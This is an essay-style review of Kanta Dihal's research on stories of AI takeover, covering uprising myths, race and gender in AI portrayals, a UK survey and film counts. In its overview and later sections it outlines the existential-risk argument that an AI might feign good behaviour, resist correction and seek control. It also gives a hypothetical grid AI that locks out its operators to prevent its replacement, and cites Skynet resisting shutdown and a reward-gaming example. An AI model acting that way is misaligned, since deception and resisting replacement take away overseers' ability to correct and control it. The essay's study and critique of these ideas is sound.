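# Kanta Dihal on stories of AI takeover and existential risk

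## Kanta Dihal and her argument in outline

Kanta Dihal is a Dutch scholar of science communication who studies the stories people tell about intelligent machines. She is an Associate Professor at Imperial College London, where she directs the master's course in science communication. Her writing on artificial intelligence (AI) covers stories from Homer to the Terminator films. She has written most of it with others, chiefly Stephen Cave of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research institute at the University of Cambridge. She and Cave argue that a small number of stories, many from Hollywood, strongly influence what the English-speaking West hopes for and fears from AI, and that these stories reflect the people who tell them.

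Dihal's argument matters to a dispute about how dangerous AI is. Some researchers think advanced AI could escape human control and kill everyone, and some of their critics reply that this is a film plot. Dihal studies where that plot comes from and how it affects people who have to make decisions about real machines.

### Career and main works

Dihal came to science from the humanities, which she notes is unusual among her colleagues at Imperial. She took first degrees in film and literary studies and in English language and culture, then wrote a master's dissertation on science books for children. In 2014 she began a doctorate in English at Oxford on how writers explain quantum physics to non-physicists.

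Quantum physics suits that sort of study because physicists still disagree about what the theory means. In the many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome of a measurement happens, each in its own branch of reality, while in other interpretations only one does. For her thesis, *The stories of quantum physics* (2017), Dihal compared popular science books and fiction, for adults and for children, from 1900 onwards. She found the same narrative devices in all of them and argued that these had given non-physicists an idea of the theory very different from that of physicists. Popularisers such as John Gribbin and Brian Cox argued openly for the interpretation they preferred, so their readers learned of a dispute that university courses tend to leave out. Dihal concluded that science and stories influence each other ("the stories shape the science, too"), and her work on AI starts from much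 the same idea.

She then spent five years at the Leverhulme Centre. Her first large project there was AI Narratives, run jointly with the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences. It brought more than 150 experts to four workshops between May 2017 and May 2018, and Dihal was on the team that produced the resulting report, the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018). From 2018 to 2022 she led Global AI Narratives, a project on how different cultures picture intelligent machines. According to the University of Cambridge, she also led an initiative called Decolonising AI. She moved to Imperial in March 2023.

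In 2018 Cave and Dihal wrote a short history of imaginary machines for the journal *Nature*. In 2019 they classified the hopes and fears in 300 works about AI and, with Kate Coughlan of the BBC, published *"Scary Robots"*, a survey of the UK public. In 2020 they published *The Whiteness of AI*, a paper on why intelligent machines so often look like White people, and *AI Narratives*, a book of essays they edited with the literary scholar Sarah Dillon. Dihal's chapter in that book, "Enslaved Minds", is her main sole-authored work on AI and reads robot uprisings alongside the history of slavery. In 2023 Cave and Dihal published a second edited book, *Imagining AI*, and, with Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney, a study of how a century of popular films portrays AI scientists.

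### Takeover in stories and in argument

The Royal Society project used the term "AI narrative" for any portrayal of a machine to which people ascribe intelligence, whether in fiction, a news report, a policy paper or a company's announcement. A takeover story is an AI narrative in which machines escape human control and dominate or destroy people. An uprising story is a takeover story in which the machines rebel, as in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot". The distinction matters because the main argument that AI could end in catastrophe involves a takeover but does not require an uprising.

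That argument concerns existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), a critique of the argument, traces it to I. J. Good in 1965 and Nick Bostrom in 2014, and breaks it into a chain from intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment. In an intelligence explosion, a machine that is good enough at designing machines could design a better one, which could design a better one still, until the result is a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. Misalignment means that the system's goal differs from the one its makers intended. This can happen by accident, because developers shape a system's behaviour through training and cannot be sure what goal they have produced. The most important step is that, whatever its goal, a system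 is more likely to reach it if it keeps running, if nobody changes the goal, and if it controls more money and computers. A system that plans well enough therefore has a reason to resist correction, and to behave well until resistance would succeed, even if it has no hatred of people and no body. If it is also far more capable than the people trying to correct it, they may lose control permanently.

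Every step in this argument is open to dispute. The explosion might stall for lack of computing power, or developers might catch a bad goal while the system is still weak. AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced AI, including this kind.

### The four claims

Dihal's case about AI stories is spread over papers with different sets of authors, and it is easier to judge in pieces. It comes to four claims:

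1. The stories in circulation are few and old.
2. They express the social position of the people who tell them.
3. They influence the public, researchers and policymakers.
4. They can draw concern away from the people AI harms most.

A reader could accept any one of these and reject the others.

*The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018), a history published in *Nature*, begins with the *Iliad*, where the god Hephaestus makes golden handmaidens with minds and voices to help in his forge. It then describes Talos, a bronze giant who patrols Crete and throws boulders at invaders, followed by a bronze head from medieval legend that could answer any question and an eighteenth-century mechanical duck that appeared to eat and defecate. Its twentieth-century examples include *R.U.R.*, HAL 9000, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Skynet, the defence network that becomes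 self-aware in the Terminator films. Cave and Dihal call rebellion "the most potent of all our AI fears".

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) sorted what they found in the 300 works into four hopes, each with a matching fear. A hope tends to turn into its matching fear as people lose control of the machine.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
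| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against its makers |

Both adjectives need some care. The 300 works may fit into eight categories only because the categories are broad, and a critic with a finer scheme might find more variety. The age of the stories also needs qualifying, because the ancient machines in Cave and Dihal's history are mostly obedient. Talos, for example, does exactly what a guard should do. The medieval tales end badly, but with the destruction of the bronze head, and no robots destroy their makers until *R.U.R.* On this account, stories of robot uprisings are only about a century old, although the dream of intelligent machines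 goes back nearly three thousand years. The uprising stories are about two centuries old if *Frankenstein* (1818) is included, though its creature is made of flesh.

In a lecture for Cambridge's Institute of Continuing Education, Dihal argued that hope and fear about AI stay so close together because people's hopes require machines with humanlike qualities, and those same qualities would leave a machine free to refuse. In this uprising story, the machine rejects the task its makers gave it. The argument for existential risk from misalignment sounds similar, but there the machine may never reject anything, and the danger is that it keeps pursuing the goal its training produced.

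**Social position.** Dihal wrote "Enslaved Minds" alone and "The Whiteness of AI" with Cave, but it was Cave who went from these readings to an explanation of who fears superintelligence. His paper *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020) starts from Aristotle, who held that people with reason are natural masters and people who lack it natural slaves. Europeans later used the same idea to justify colonial conquest, and American psychologists of the early twentieth century used intelligence tests to rank races. Cave suggests that people in a culture with that history will readily expect a cleverer machine to enslave them. He cites the researcher Kate Crawford's observation that the loudest voices on the dangers of superintelligence belong to affluent white men, and offers the explanation that these men have the most to lose, because their privileges have long rested on a claim to superior intelligence.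 Dihal appears in the paper only in the acknowledgements, where Cave thanks her and others for comments.

This explanation is ingenious but hard to check. Cave offers no data on whether fear of superintelligence rises with privilege, and there is a more ordinary explanation for the same pattern. Affluent white men are heavily represented in computing, where people first took up the subject. Cave reports that women held about one in five technical jobs at Google and Microsoft. If men dominate the field, they will supply most of its prominent voices on any topic, including those who offer reassurance.

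In *Hopes and Fears*, Dihal and Cave write that perceptions of AI can influence how people develop, deploy and regulate it. The Royal Society team worked from the same idea, and Dihal, writing alone, made a similar argument about quantum physics. She has also advised the House of Lords and the United Nations, among others, on how AI is portrayed and perceived.

One of her examples concerns Isaac Asimov, the science-fiction writer whose robots must obey a short set of laws, starting with a ban on harming people. In *From Homer to HAL*, a University of Cambridge feature on the AI Narratives project, Dihal remarked that a 100-page US Navy report refers to these laws, and called this "slightly terrifying". She explained that Asimov's laws exist to drive plots, which depend on the laws going wrong. This is a fair warning about mistaking fiction for engineering, but weak evidence of influence.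 The reference shows that the report's writers knew Asimov's work, not that the Navy built or bought anything differently. The claim also covers three groups of people, and a story could easily frighten the public without influencing engineers.

The Royal Society team warned that too much emphasis on implausible AI and humanoid robots could overshadow the kinds of harm AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, surveillance and exploited labour. This is the closest any of these works comes to saying that takeover stories distract from present harms. The finding came from group workshops, and Dihal was one member of the team.

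In "The Whiteness of AI", Cave and Dihal make a related point about jobs. They argue that public debate dwells on the threat automation poses to white-collar professionals, although AI is likely to hurt marginalised groups more. Writing alone, Cave contrasts the worry about unemployed lawyers with the neglect of migrants, the poor and others whom automated systems already target, though he grants that the lawyers may have a point. Neither argument is about extinction, and extending them to claim that talk of extinction crowds out talk of bias would require separate evidence. Attention could shift from one danger to the other, or it could grow for both if a frightening film interests people in AI who would otherwise have ignored it.

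### Stories and the likelihood of a takeover

Accepting all four claims would not commit Dihal, or anyone else, to an estimate of how likely an AI takeover is. Suppose most people got their idea of asteroid impacts from *Armageddon*, the 1998 film in which oil drillers blow up an asteroid. That would explain why their picture of the danger was silly, but the danger itself would still depend on the orbits of asteroids. Likewise, the chance that an AI system escapes control depends on what goals training produces and on whether people can find and correct a bad one, and a history of robots on stage and screen cannot settle either question.

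Such a history can help people judge how far to trust their first reaction. Someone who finds a takeover plausible mainly because the plot is familiar should discount that feeling, as should someone who finds it absurd because it reminds them of Arnold Schwarzenegger. Many people who take existential risk seriously also dislike the Terminator comparison, partly because it leads the public to expect a metal skeleton with a gun, when a misaligned system might look like ordinary software doing its job well.

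The Royal Society team did make one claim about the technology itself when they wrote in 2018 that many AI narratives dwell on things that are decades if not centuries away. That forecast needs technical evidence to support it, and AI has since advanced much faster than they predicted.

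## Readings of fiction and what they say about fear of takeover

Dihal bases her account of takeover stories mostly on reading them. Her broadest reading is the scheme of four hopes and four fears in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, written with Cave. The scheme covers serious predictions as well as plots, because they drew on both non-fiction and fiction. They cite films such as *WALL-E* and *Her* and E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), but also the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions, a White House report on AI policy and the manifesto of Ted Kaczynski, the anti-technology terrorist.

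### How a hope turns into a fear

In Digital Earth's interview *Break the Digital Monoculture*, Dihal presented the four hopes almost as a sequence. Nobody wants to spend a greatly extended life on drudgery, so machines should do the work. They could then also provide company, and a powerful machine could defend this way of life against any threat.

Cave wrote a separate chapter on the hope of living on by copying one's mind into a computer. Davidson's *Humanizing Machines and Dehumanizing Humans* summarises the problems Cave found with this hope: a mind might not stay sane without a body, and a copy might not be the same person, especially if there are several copies.

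In her Cambridge lecture, Dihal traced the link between hope and fear to the humanlike qualities that would let a machine refuse. That explanation fits the fear of uprising much better than the other three fears. A machine with no will of its own can make a worker redundant by doing the job well. Inhumanity and alienation can also come about when machines do exactly what people asked, because people may dislike the result of a hope that comes true.

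Talos and the Terminator show how the hope for dominance turns into the fear of an uprising once a guard chooses its own targets. In the Digital Earth interview, Dihal called Talos the first killer robot and followed the figure through the bronze knights of medieval stories to the Terminator. The humanoid soldier has changed little, but it now attacks more people. Talos throws boulders at invaders and leaves the Cretans alone. Skynet also starts out as a defence system, but then, in the film's words as quoted in Stuff's *Should AI be able to give a kill order* (2026), it "saw all humans as a threat". Making Talos wait for permission before each throw would have let the Cretans control its targets, but the delay would have allowed some pirates to land.

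### Robot uprisings and slave revolts

In her chapter *Enslaved Minds*, Dihal asks whether a machine could be right to rebel. She begins with the hope of a life without work. Through most of history, people who lived this way relied on the labour of an exploited underclass. Machines have since taken over the worst of the manual labour. Giving a machine muscle power raises no great moral difficulty, but she argues that giving it a mind does. Enslaved people were justified in rebelling, and intelligent machines might be justified for the same reason.

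Her earliest case is Čapek's *R.U.R.*, whose title stands for Rossum's Universal Robots. "Robot" comes from *robota*, Czech for forced labour. According to *Prove You're Not a Robot* in the Los Angeles Review of Books, the company in the play makes artificial workers on a remote island and ships them all over the world. Their owners trade them as goods, and when the robots revolt, they kill nearly everyone.

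In Ridley Scott's *Blade Runner* (1982), androids known as replicants escape from forced labour on other planets and come to Earth, where a policeman hunts them down. The essay *Revolt Against the Robot Revolution* describes him as a slave catcher. The film supports that reading, since the replicants' leader tells him that to live in fear is to be a slave. By then many viewers side with the replicants.

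In the third case, Jo Walton's Thessaly trilogy (2014–2016), the wrong done to robots comes to light through argument, without a massacre. In the first novel, *The Just City*, the goddess Athene sets up the ideal city of Plato's *Republic* and provides robots, called workers, to do the chores. According to the review in The Register (2015), Socrates arrives five years later and starts asking questions about them. The city also includes Kebes, who cannot forgive his own enslavement even though the rules require citizens to forget their pasts. Costero-Quiroga and Díaz Bourgeal, in *Women philosophers and enslaved robots*, connect the workers with women, whose labour is also easy to overlook and undervalue.

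On Dihal's account, then, a revolt may be justified if the machine has a mind and its owners hold it in servitude, but that doesn't justify everything the rebels do. *AI Apocalypse Robot Rebellion* (2024), a philosopher's blog post, accepts that mistreated robots could have a just cause but points out that a war on all of humanity would treat everyone as guilty. By that standard, the robots of *R.U.R.* have a good complaint but commit an atrocity. The post adds that people who want to build artificial workers in order to own them would have less reason to do so if they had to give the workers pay and time off.

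Whether an intelligent machine would have a reason to rebel depends largely on what counts as a mind. A chess program plays better than its owner, but hardly anyone thinks it has a grievance. If the wrong of slavery depends on the victim's capacity to suffer or to want a different life, a machine could be very intelligent and still have nothing to rebel against. The expectation that it would want freedom also needs support. The essay *AI slaves* (2018) attributes this expectation to a widespread view that servitude is incompatible with having a mind. Human slaves wanted to be free, but a mind designed by engineers might not. Making a contented servant might still be wrong, though such a servant would be unlikely to revolt.

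Leah Henrickson (2020), who reviewed the book containing Dihal's chapter, quotes Dihal's conclusion that uprising stories reflect "much older accounts of intelligent people being used as tools" and are not about the technology. Dihal does not present the chapter as a forecast.

### Why the rebels are White

White actors play all the replicants in *Blade Runner*, which is odd if uprising stories descend from slave revolts. In "The Whiteness of AI", Cave and Dihal try to explain this using the sociologist Joe Feagin's idea of a White racial frame, a set of assumptions that treats White people as the norm and ranks others below them.

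Cave and Dihal first show that people see race in machines. In one experiment they cite, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues coloured pictures of a humanoid robot to match White or Black skin and asked people to state its race. Between 53% and 70% gave the race that matched the colour, while 7% to 20% chose "does not apply". Other researchers adapted a video game in which players must shoot only armed targets, and found that players showed a similar bias against Black robots as against Black people. Cave and Dihal then give examples of White machines among real robots, voice assistants, stock images and films.

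Cave and Dihal think AI is portrayed as White partly because White designers and directors make machines that look like themselves. This doesn't fully explain it, they argue, because the same industries have often portrayed aliens as non-White. Ming the Merciless, the emperor who fights Flash Gordon, is an East Asian stereotype. Cave and Dihal conclude that AI in particular is portrayed as White because it is associated with three attributes that the White racial frame reserves for White people.

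Cave and Dihal link the Whiteness of imagined AI to intelligence, professional status and power. Europeans justified colonial rule partly by claiming to be cleverer than the people they conquered, and they regarded their own thought as universal and everyone else's as limited by body and culture. A machine with *general* intelligence therefore suggests a White mind. Much current discussion is about AI that could do the work of lawyers or doctors, and White institutions long kept people who were not White out of those professions. When White people imagine beings more powerful than themselves, Cave and Dihal argue, they picture an exaggerated version of themselves, such as Arnold Schwarzenegger, rather than a race they have been taught to consider inferior. On this view, the replicants in *Blade Runner* are White because the audience has to accept them as worthy opponents, even though the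 plot is taken from slave revolts.

They add an explanation that concerns servants more than rebels. Wealthy people's leisure depends heavily on the labour of working-class women of colour, and a White robot that did the cooking and cleaning would let its owners imagine a comfortable future without any people of colour in it.

The argument about power is the most relevant to takeover, but I would give it less weight than the evidence that people see race in robots.

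Ming, a conqueror from another planet, comes from a long line of stories in which White writers imagined East Asian invaders overrunning their societies. White audiences could evidently imagine being defeated by people they looked down on. Cave and Dihal might answer that audiences feared Ming's cruelty without thinking him superior, but then "superior" has to mean something narrower than "able to conquer us".

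Quillette's *The White of the AI* criticises the paper's evidence instead. The critic counts only 39 images in the paper, 35 of them from two Google searches. Two of the 17 pictures from the first search show recognisably white bodies, both plastic, and the critic finds the blue backgrounds more noticeable than the white figures. The 18 pictures from the second search show fewer than ten different robots. The critic adds that plastic is often white and that a white robot suggests race about as much as a white fridge does.

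The complaint about the searches is fair, since two pages of results are a small sample. The fridge objection is weaker, because Bartneck's participants did assign races to robots. But his team used skin tones, so their result does not show that people see plain white plastic as a White person. The Quillette critic also says the paper leaves out awkward cases such as the television series *Westworld*, but the paper mentions that series as a recent exception.

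The philosopher Shelley Park (2021), in *More than Skin Deep*, accepts much of the paper but thinks it treats Whiteness as too uniform. Gender also matters. Companies sell assistants with soft female voices, while 14 of the 18 robots in the second search look like pensive men. White machines in films may also be childlike, worn out or not very bright. Park disagrees most strikingly about the Terminator, whom she sees as a "dark" figure who moves through the night with glowing red eyes, played by an actor Hollywood often cast as a grotesque outsider. She reads the film as a story about savages overrunning morally superior White people. She also suggests that slave-revolt plots express White people's fear of their own monstrosity, since the audience knows who the slaveholders were.

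In their reply, *Race and AI*, Cave and Dihal argue that portrayals can be varied without being racially diverse. White characters, human or machine, can fill almost any role because they are seen through the White racial frame as simply human, while people of colour get a narrow set of stereotyped roles. Designers therefore face a dilemma, since a White robot reinforces the link between Whiteness and intelligence, but a robot servant of another race repeats the older insult of casting people of colour as servants. Cave and Dihal discuss making machines less humanlike, criticising the stereotypes openly, and showing powerful AI as non-White.

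The reply answers Park's point about variety, but the disagreement over Schwarzenegger shows a weakness in the method. If the same actor can stand for both White superiority and the savage who threatens it, researchers cannot tell from the film alone which fear its audience felt. The claim about roles is easier to test, because researchers could count the parts that White and non-White machines play.

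### Intelligence and the right to rule

Cave extends the argument about power in "The Problem with Intelligence", linking fear of superintelligence to the old belief that the clever should rule. He notes that H. G. Wells had already made this connection with the Martians in *The War of the Worlds*. Cave thinks privileged men faced with a superintelligence would have to either hand it their position or give up the idea that intelligence entitles anyone to such a position. People outside that elite might worry less, because others who claim to be superior already oppress them.

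This history does not fully explain the fear of takeover. Aristotle claimed that the more intelligent *ought* to rule, but people who worry about superintelligence usually claim only that it *could* rule. They can reject Aristotle's view and still think that a much better planner would be hard to stop. People who are already oppressed may not have less to fear either, since a new ruler could be worse.

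Cave's history helps counter the assumption that a clever machine would want to dominate. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* makes the same point with animals. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight, so the wish to dominate seems to be linked to testosterone more than to intelligence. This is a good reply to that assumption, but it does not answer the standard existential-risk argument, in which a system seeks control because control helps it achieve some other goal.

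### The same machine as rebel and as servant

Suppose an AI system runs a country's electricity grid, and its operators plan to replace it with a newer system. The night before the replacement, the AI locks them out of their computers.

In one version, the system is a rebel that has worked for years without rest, understands that it is property, and wants to go on existing. In the other, it wants nothing for itself and locks the operators out because it predicts that the changeover will cause a blackout, and its developers trained it to keep the minutes without power as low as possible.

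The operators lose control in both cases, but the remedies differ. They might have avoided the rebellion by treating the system better, and they might still end it by offering freedom. Nobody has wronged the second system, so offering it freedom would achieve nothing. Its developers needed to give it a better goal or find the problem in testing, which could be difficult because its record would look excellent until the lockout. The cases also differ morally, because only the rebel might have a just cause.

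"Enslaved Minds" helps explain why the first version comes to mind so easily, but the rebel machine's history in fiction doesn't make it impossible. If engineers built machines that suffered and resented it, people would have reason to fear them, whatever Čapek had in mind in 1920.

The wrong-goal story also has precursors. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known example is a machine that uses up the world's resources making paperclips. City AM's *Malevolent superintelligence?* dismisses it as straight out of "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a poem of 1797 in which an enchanted broom fetches water until the house floods. The resemblance shows only that people noticed long ago how literal obedience can go wrong. The article also says Bostrom expects machines to be hostile, although the paperclip machine needs no hostility.

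Henrickson reports that in the last chapter of *AI Narratives*, Gabriel Recchia contrasts the rebellions on screen with a real AI system that had to keep a pancake in the air as long as possible and did so by flinging it. Recchia thinks it a shame that popular films neglect failures of this kind. The example shows that a system can satisfy its instructions while defeating their purpose, but not whether a far more capable system could do the same and also resist correction.

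### The dispute over the Terminator

TechCentral's *Our machines could one day threaten us* (2014) argues that the risks of AI "in no way resemble" the popular image of the Terminator, a monster known for its strength and armour. Software could do great damage without either, so many safety advocates find the comparison a hindrance. The Scientific American article also objects to the comparison, but for nearly the opposite reason, arguing that worry about a Terminator scenario distracts people from real dangers such as AI weapons.

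Comparing AI risk to *The Terminator* is more apt than critics allow if the comparison is to Skynet rather than the metal skeleton. According to the plot summary in Vice's *Terminator Got the AI Takeover Wrong*, Skynet turned on its creators after it saw that they planned to shut it down. This is close to the reason the existential-risk argument gives for a system to resist its operators. Skynet has no years of forced labour to avenge, so the most famous takeover story fits Dihal's reading of uprisings as slave revolts less well than *Blade Runner* does.

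The film still gets important things wrong from the safety advocates' point of view. Skynet becomes self-aware, which their argument does not depend on, and it attacks openly and immediately, whereas a careful planner would wait until nobody could stop it. A viewer who took the film as a guide would watch for signs of consciousness or aggression and might trust a system that showed neither.

The comparison can also apply to AI that isn't superintelligent. Stuff brought up Skynet in a March 2026 article about whether AI should be able to give a kill order. A fairly simple system with authority to fire could start a disaster by misreading a radar signal. The part of the film relevant to that danger is the decision to put a machine in charge of the weapons.

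## Surveys, film counts and studies across cultures

Interpreting a film can suggest what a fear means, but not how many people have it. For *"Scary Robots"*, published in 2019, Dihal, Cave and Coughlan surveyed the British public about the four hopes and four fears that Dihal and Cave had found in stories. The market research company GfK ran the survey online for the BBC, and the researchers weighted the 1,078 completed responses to match the UK population.

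### What the British public made of eight stories

Respondents first said whether they had heard of AI (85% had) and how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who gave a description, 42% mentioned computers doing something like thinking or learning, and 25% mentioned robots. Some just wrote "scary" or "creepy".

They then read eight one-sentence claims about what AI might do, one for each hope and fear. They said which claims they had heard before and rated each on ten-point scales for how they felt about it and how likely they thought it was. The percentages below for feeling and likelihood count only people who chose one of the three points at the relevant end of the scale.

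| Narrative | What AI might do | Had heard it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | Make daily life easier | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Immortality | Let us live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Gratification | Become the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Dominance | Provide smarter weapons | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Obsolescence | Replace the need for humans | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
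| Alienation | Become better company than people | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Uprising | Make computers more powerful than us | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |
| Inhumanity | Make us more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |

Only Ease and Immortality excited more people than they worried. The perfect friend and the smarter weapons were also meant to be hopes, but both caused more concern than excitement, which fits Cave and Dihal's idea that each hope contains its own fear. The figure for Obsolescence is harder to interpret because its wording covered relationships as well as jobs, an oversight the researchers acknowledge, and so overlapped with Alienation.

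The Uprising sentence was only that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us", which is closer to the idea of superintelligence than to a slave revolt. It did not mention rebellion or violence, and a respondent could have been thinking of chess programs or share trading. The 45% who were concerned therefore cannot be taken as the share who fear a Terminator.

The four best-known narratives in the table were also the four that most people thought likely. This could mean that repetition makes a story believable, or that people repeat the stories they already find believable. But better-known stories were not always more worrying. Only a fifth of respondents had heard the Alienation story, but it worried as many people as Obsolescence, which more than half had heard.

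Dihal has described the survey's findings about films more strongly than the paper does. In Research Comms Podcast's *Interview with AI expert, Dr Kanta Dihal*, from her Cambridge years, she said the films that "influenced most people" were *The Terminator*, Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* and *I, Robot*. But only 14 respondents mentioned fiction, of whom six named *A.I.*, two *The Terminator* and one *I, Robot*. They named these films while describing AI to a friend and were not asked what had influenced them. Spielberg's film may have been named most often because the question contained its title. In the paper, Dihal and her co-authors call the sample too small for valid conclusions.

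Experts seem more confident than the public that *The Terminator* influences how people see AI. In the interviews reported in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, experts considered science fiction the strongest influence on public perception, and *The Terminator* was their most common example. They may be right, since people can be influenced by a film without citing it, but the British survey provides little evidence for this.

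A larger survey of the same kind could not show that films caused the fear either, because it measured attitudes once and did not record what people had watched. Respondents may have met the Uprising story in a newspaper, or remembered the film because they already distrusted computers. People with lower incomes and fewer qualifications were less likely to know the story (39% against 47%), which surprised the researchers because tabloids so often illustrate AI news with pictures from the Terminator films. This finding counts against a simple account of media influence.

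In the survey, 62% of people also said they did not feel able to influence how AI develops. Some blamed their age ("Who is going to listen to an 80 year old?"), while others thought nobody could stop the technology or that companies and politicians would never ask them. Feeling powerless was unrelated to which of the eight stories people knew, so the survey provides no evidence that takeover stories caused it.

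In later research, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked a nationally representative sample for their own metaphors for AI, and collected more than 12,000 responses over 12 months for *From tools to thieves*. This approach avoids suggesting an uprising to respondents, but it makes concern about a particular danger harder to measure. As the title suggests, the answers included thieves as well as tools, and the thief metaphor presents AI as a threat without implying that it wants to rule the world.

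People may also now hear about extinction from researchers before they connect it with a film. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic that September, when millions learned that leading AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. It followed a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. A survey taken after the panic would need to separate the influence of Hollywood from that of people who build AI.

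### Who builds AI on screen

In *Who Makes AI?* (2023), Cave, Dihal and colleagues looked at the people who create AI in films. They began with 1,413 high-earning or prize-winning films from 1920 to 2020. According to Barker, in *How do you picture AI scientists?*, the team took the titles from lists by *The Guardian*, *Science* and *Wired UK*, among others. They defined AI as autonomous technology, which included the Terminator but excluded Frankenstein's creature. That left 142 films, of which 86 showed or mentioned someone who made the AI.

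These films portray 116 makers of AI, of whom nine (8%) are female, compared with 22% of the real AI workforce. The count includes cases such as nine corporations led by men, a female alien from *Transformers* and an emoji who runs a company. Counting only human individuals gives a similar result, with 7 women and 88 men. Five of the nine female makers are a man's employee, wife or daughter. Of the 38 makers whom the researchers classed as geniuses, 37 are male.

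The comparison with the real workforce is not entirely fair, because it sets a century of films against a recent figure. No woman in the sample makes an AI before Frau Farbissina in *Austin Powers* (1997), so the older films lower the average. Choosing films by revenue and prizes also favours big productions, and the sample leaves out television, games and novels. The finding that no woman was the sole director of any of the 142 films depends partly on how the researchers recorded gender. Barker explains that they went by how directors presented themselves when a film was released, so the *Matrix* films count as directed by men, although both Wachowski sisters have since come out as trans women.

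In the University of Cambridge's *Cinema has helped 'entrench' gender inequality in AI*, Dihal warned that such stereotypes could become "a self-fulfilling prophecy". The team's best-known evidence for this is a survey in which 63% of women working in science and technology said that Dana Scully, the scientist in *The X-Files*, was a role model. 21st Century Fox, the company behind the series, co-published the survey. The 63% figure also covers only women already in the field, so it is not enough on its own to conclude that Scully led them there.

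The study supports Dihal's claim that popular films give a narrow picture of who builds AI. Its main limitation for the argument about takeover is that it counted AI makers rather than plots, so it does not show how many of the 142 films end with machines in charge.

### Astro Boy, Doraemon and the Terminator abroad

Dihal told the Research Comms Podcast that Global AI Narratives grew out of her work on the English-speaking West, where a few stories kept coming up. The project led to *Imagining AI*. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence says the book has 25 chapters, arranged by region, in which scholars and artists interpret material from ancient philosophy to science fiction and government policy. This approach is good for finding stories that an English-speaking researcher would miss, but it doesn't measure how many people in each country know or believe them. DeepMind Ethics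 & Society, part of an AI company, helped fund the project.

Some of the stories are ancient. In her interview with Digital Earth, Dihal mentioned a Chinese tale in which a robot dressed as a woman passes for human, and an Indian one in which silver robots guard the Buddha's body.

Dihal mainly contrasts these stories with those of modern Japan, which she says have mostly shown intelligent machines as friends since the early twentieth century. Astro Boy, a robot child created by the cartoonist Osamu Tezuka, is helpful and easy to sympathise with. Doraemon, a cuddly blue robot cat from the future, followed a generation later. Dihal thinks it matters that one of the country's most famous robots does not look human, because people who grew up with it have less reason to expect robots to look like metal men.

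A popular explanation for Japanese acceptance of robots is that Japanese religion sees spirits in everything, so a robot is just one more kind of being. MIT Media Lab's *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not* quotes Tezuka as saying that the Japanese accept robots as easily as insects or rocks. Dihal calls this explanation a "shortcut" and says the reality is much more complex. The explanation ignores how Japan has changed over its history. Scholars of religion have also argued that the popular image of Shinto as a timeless nature religion owes much to writers of the late twentieth century.

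Dihal attributes Japan's interest in care robots partly to the stories and partly to the country's ageing population. She says that losing jobs to machines is a more pressing problem in India. These circumstances could explain much of the difference in attitudes even if people in both countries had grown up with Doraemon.

American stories have still spread widely. Dihal told Digital Earth that the Terminator is known almost everywhere, which she connects with colonialism. Colonial powers suppressed local languages and writing, then filled the gap with their own stories. Hollywood films now arrive alongside American technology, and she argues that misunderstandings follow when they clash with what people already expect of intelligent machines. She gives no example in either interview.

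Japanese audiences know the Terminator too, yet by Dihal's account they feel more positive about robots than people in many other places. So knowing a takeover story is evidently not enough to make people fear robots, although friendlier local stories may weaken its effect.

### Whose ideas dominate, and what Dihal would change

According to the description of Cave and Dihal's *Imagining AI* (2023), Hollywood stories dominate perceptions of AI in the English-speaking West and beyond, while a "disproportionately white, male, US-based elite" shapes much of the technology. On the podcast, Dihal said that Silicon Valley developers tend to imagine an intelligent being as someone like themselves, as she and Cave argue in "The Whiteness of AI". She also sees their influence in how researchers have tested AI, choosing chess, quizzes and video games, the hobbies of wealthy men, and ignoring skills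 such as caring for people.

Her remedy begins with showing where the familiar stories came from and whom they leave out. She also wants new stories, and told Digital Earth that authors in Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa are already writing them, drawing on their own lives and with an openly anti-colonial purpose. She takes the success of *Black Panther* as a sign that audiences will accept something different. *Who Makes AI?* (Cave, Dihal and colleagues, 2023), a shorter article on the film study's findings, calls for film-makers to show women leading AI work, since adding more female scientists who die or take orders would not help much.

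She has also tried to change the pictures that accompany news about AI. In their guide *Better Images of AI*, Dihal and Duarte (2023) advise against white robots, glowing brains, descending code and copies of Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam*. They based the guide on roundtables and workshops with more than 100 experts. AI Myths' *AI equals shiny humanoid robots* reports that the researcher Beth Singler found 79 versions of the Michelangelo picture, and that the human hand was white in all of them and male in all but one. Dihal and Duarte recommend showing the people who use or build a system, and only what that system can really do. An article about AI in farming could show a farm.

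The guide, which names Dihal as one of its two authors, also warns that pictures of robots deep in thought feed unrealistic fears and expectations of imminent superintelligence, and that this "overshadows current concerns about AI". It does not measure whether such pictures reduce concern about problems such as biased software.

Its description of AI technologies as "highly specialised" is out of date, since a single model can now translate, write software and answer medical questions. Its rule about showing only what AI can do also makes articles about future dangers hard to illustrate, whether or not the dangers are real. And editors have practical reasons for using pictures of robots. AI is hard to photograph, as the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?* points out, and an abstract robot looks like a safe choice.

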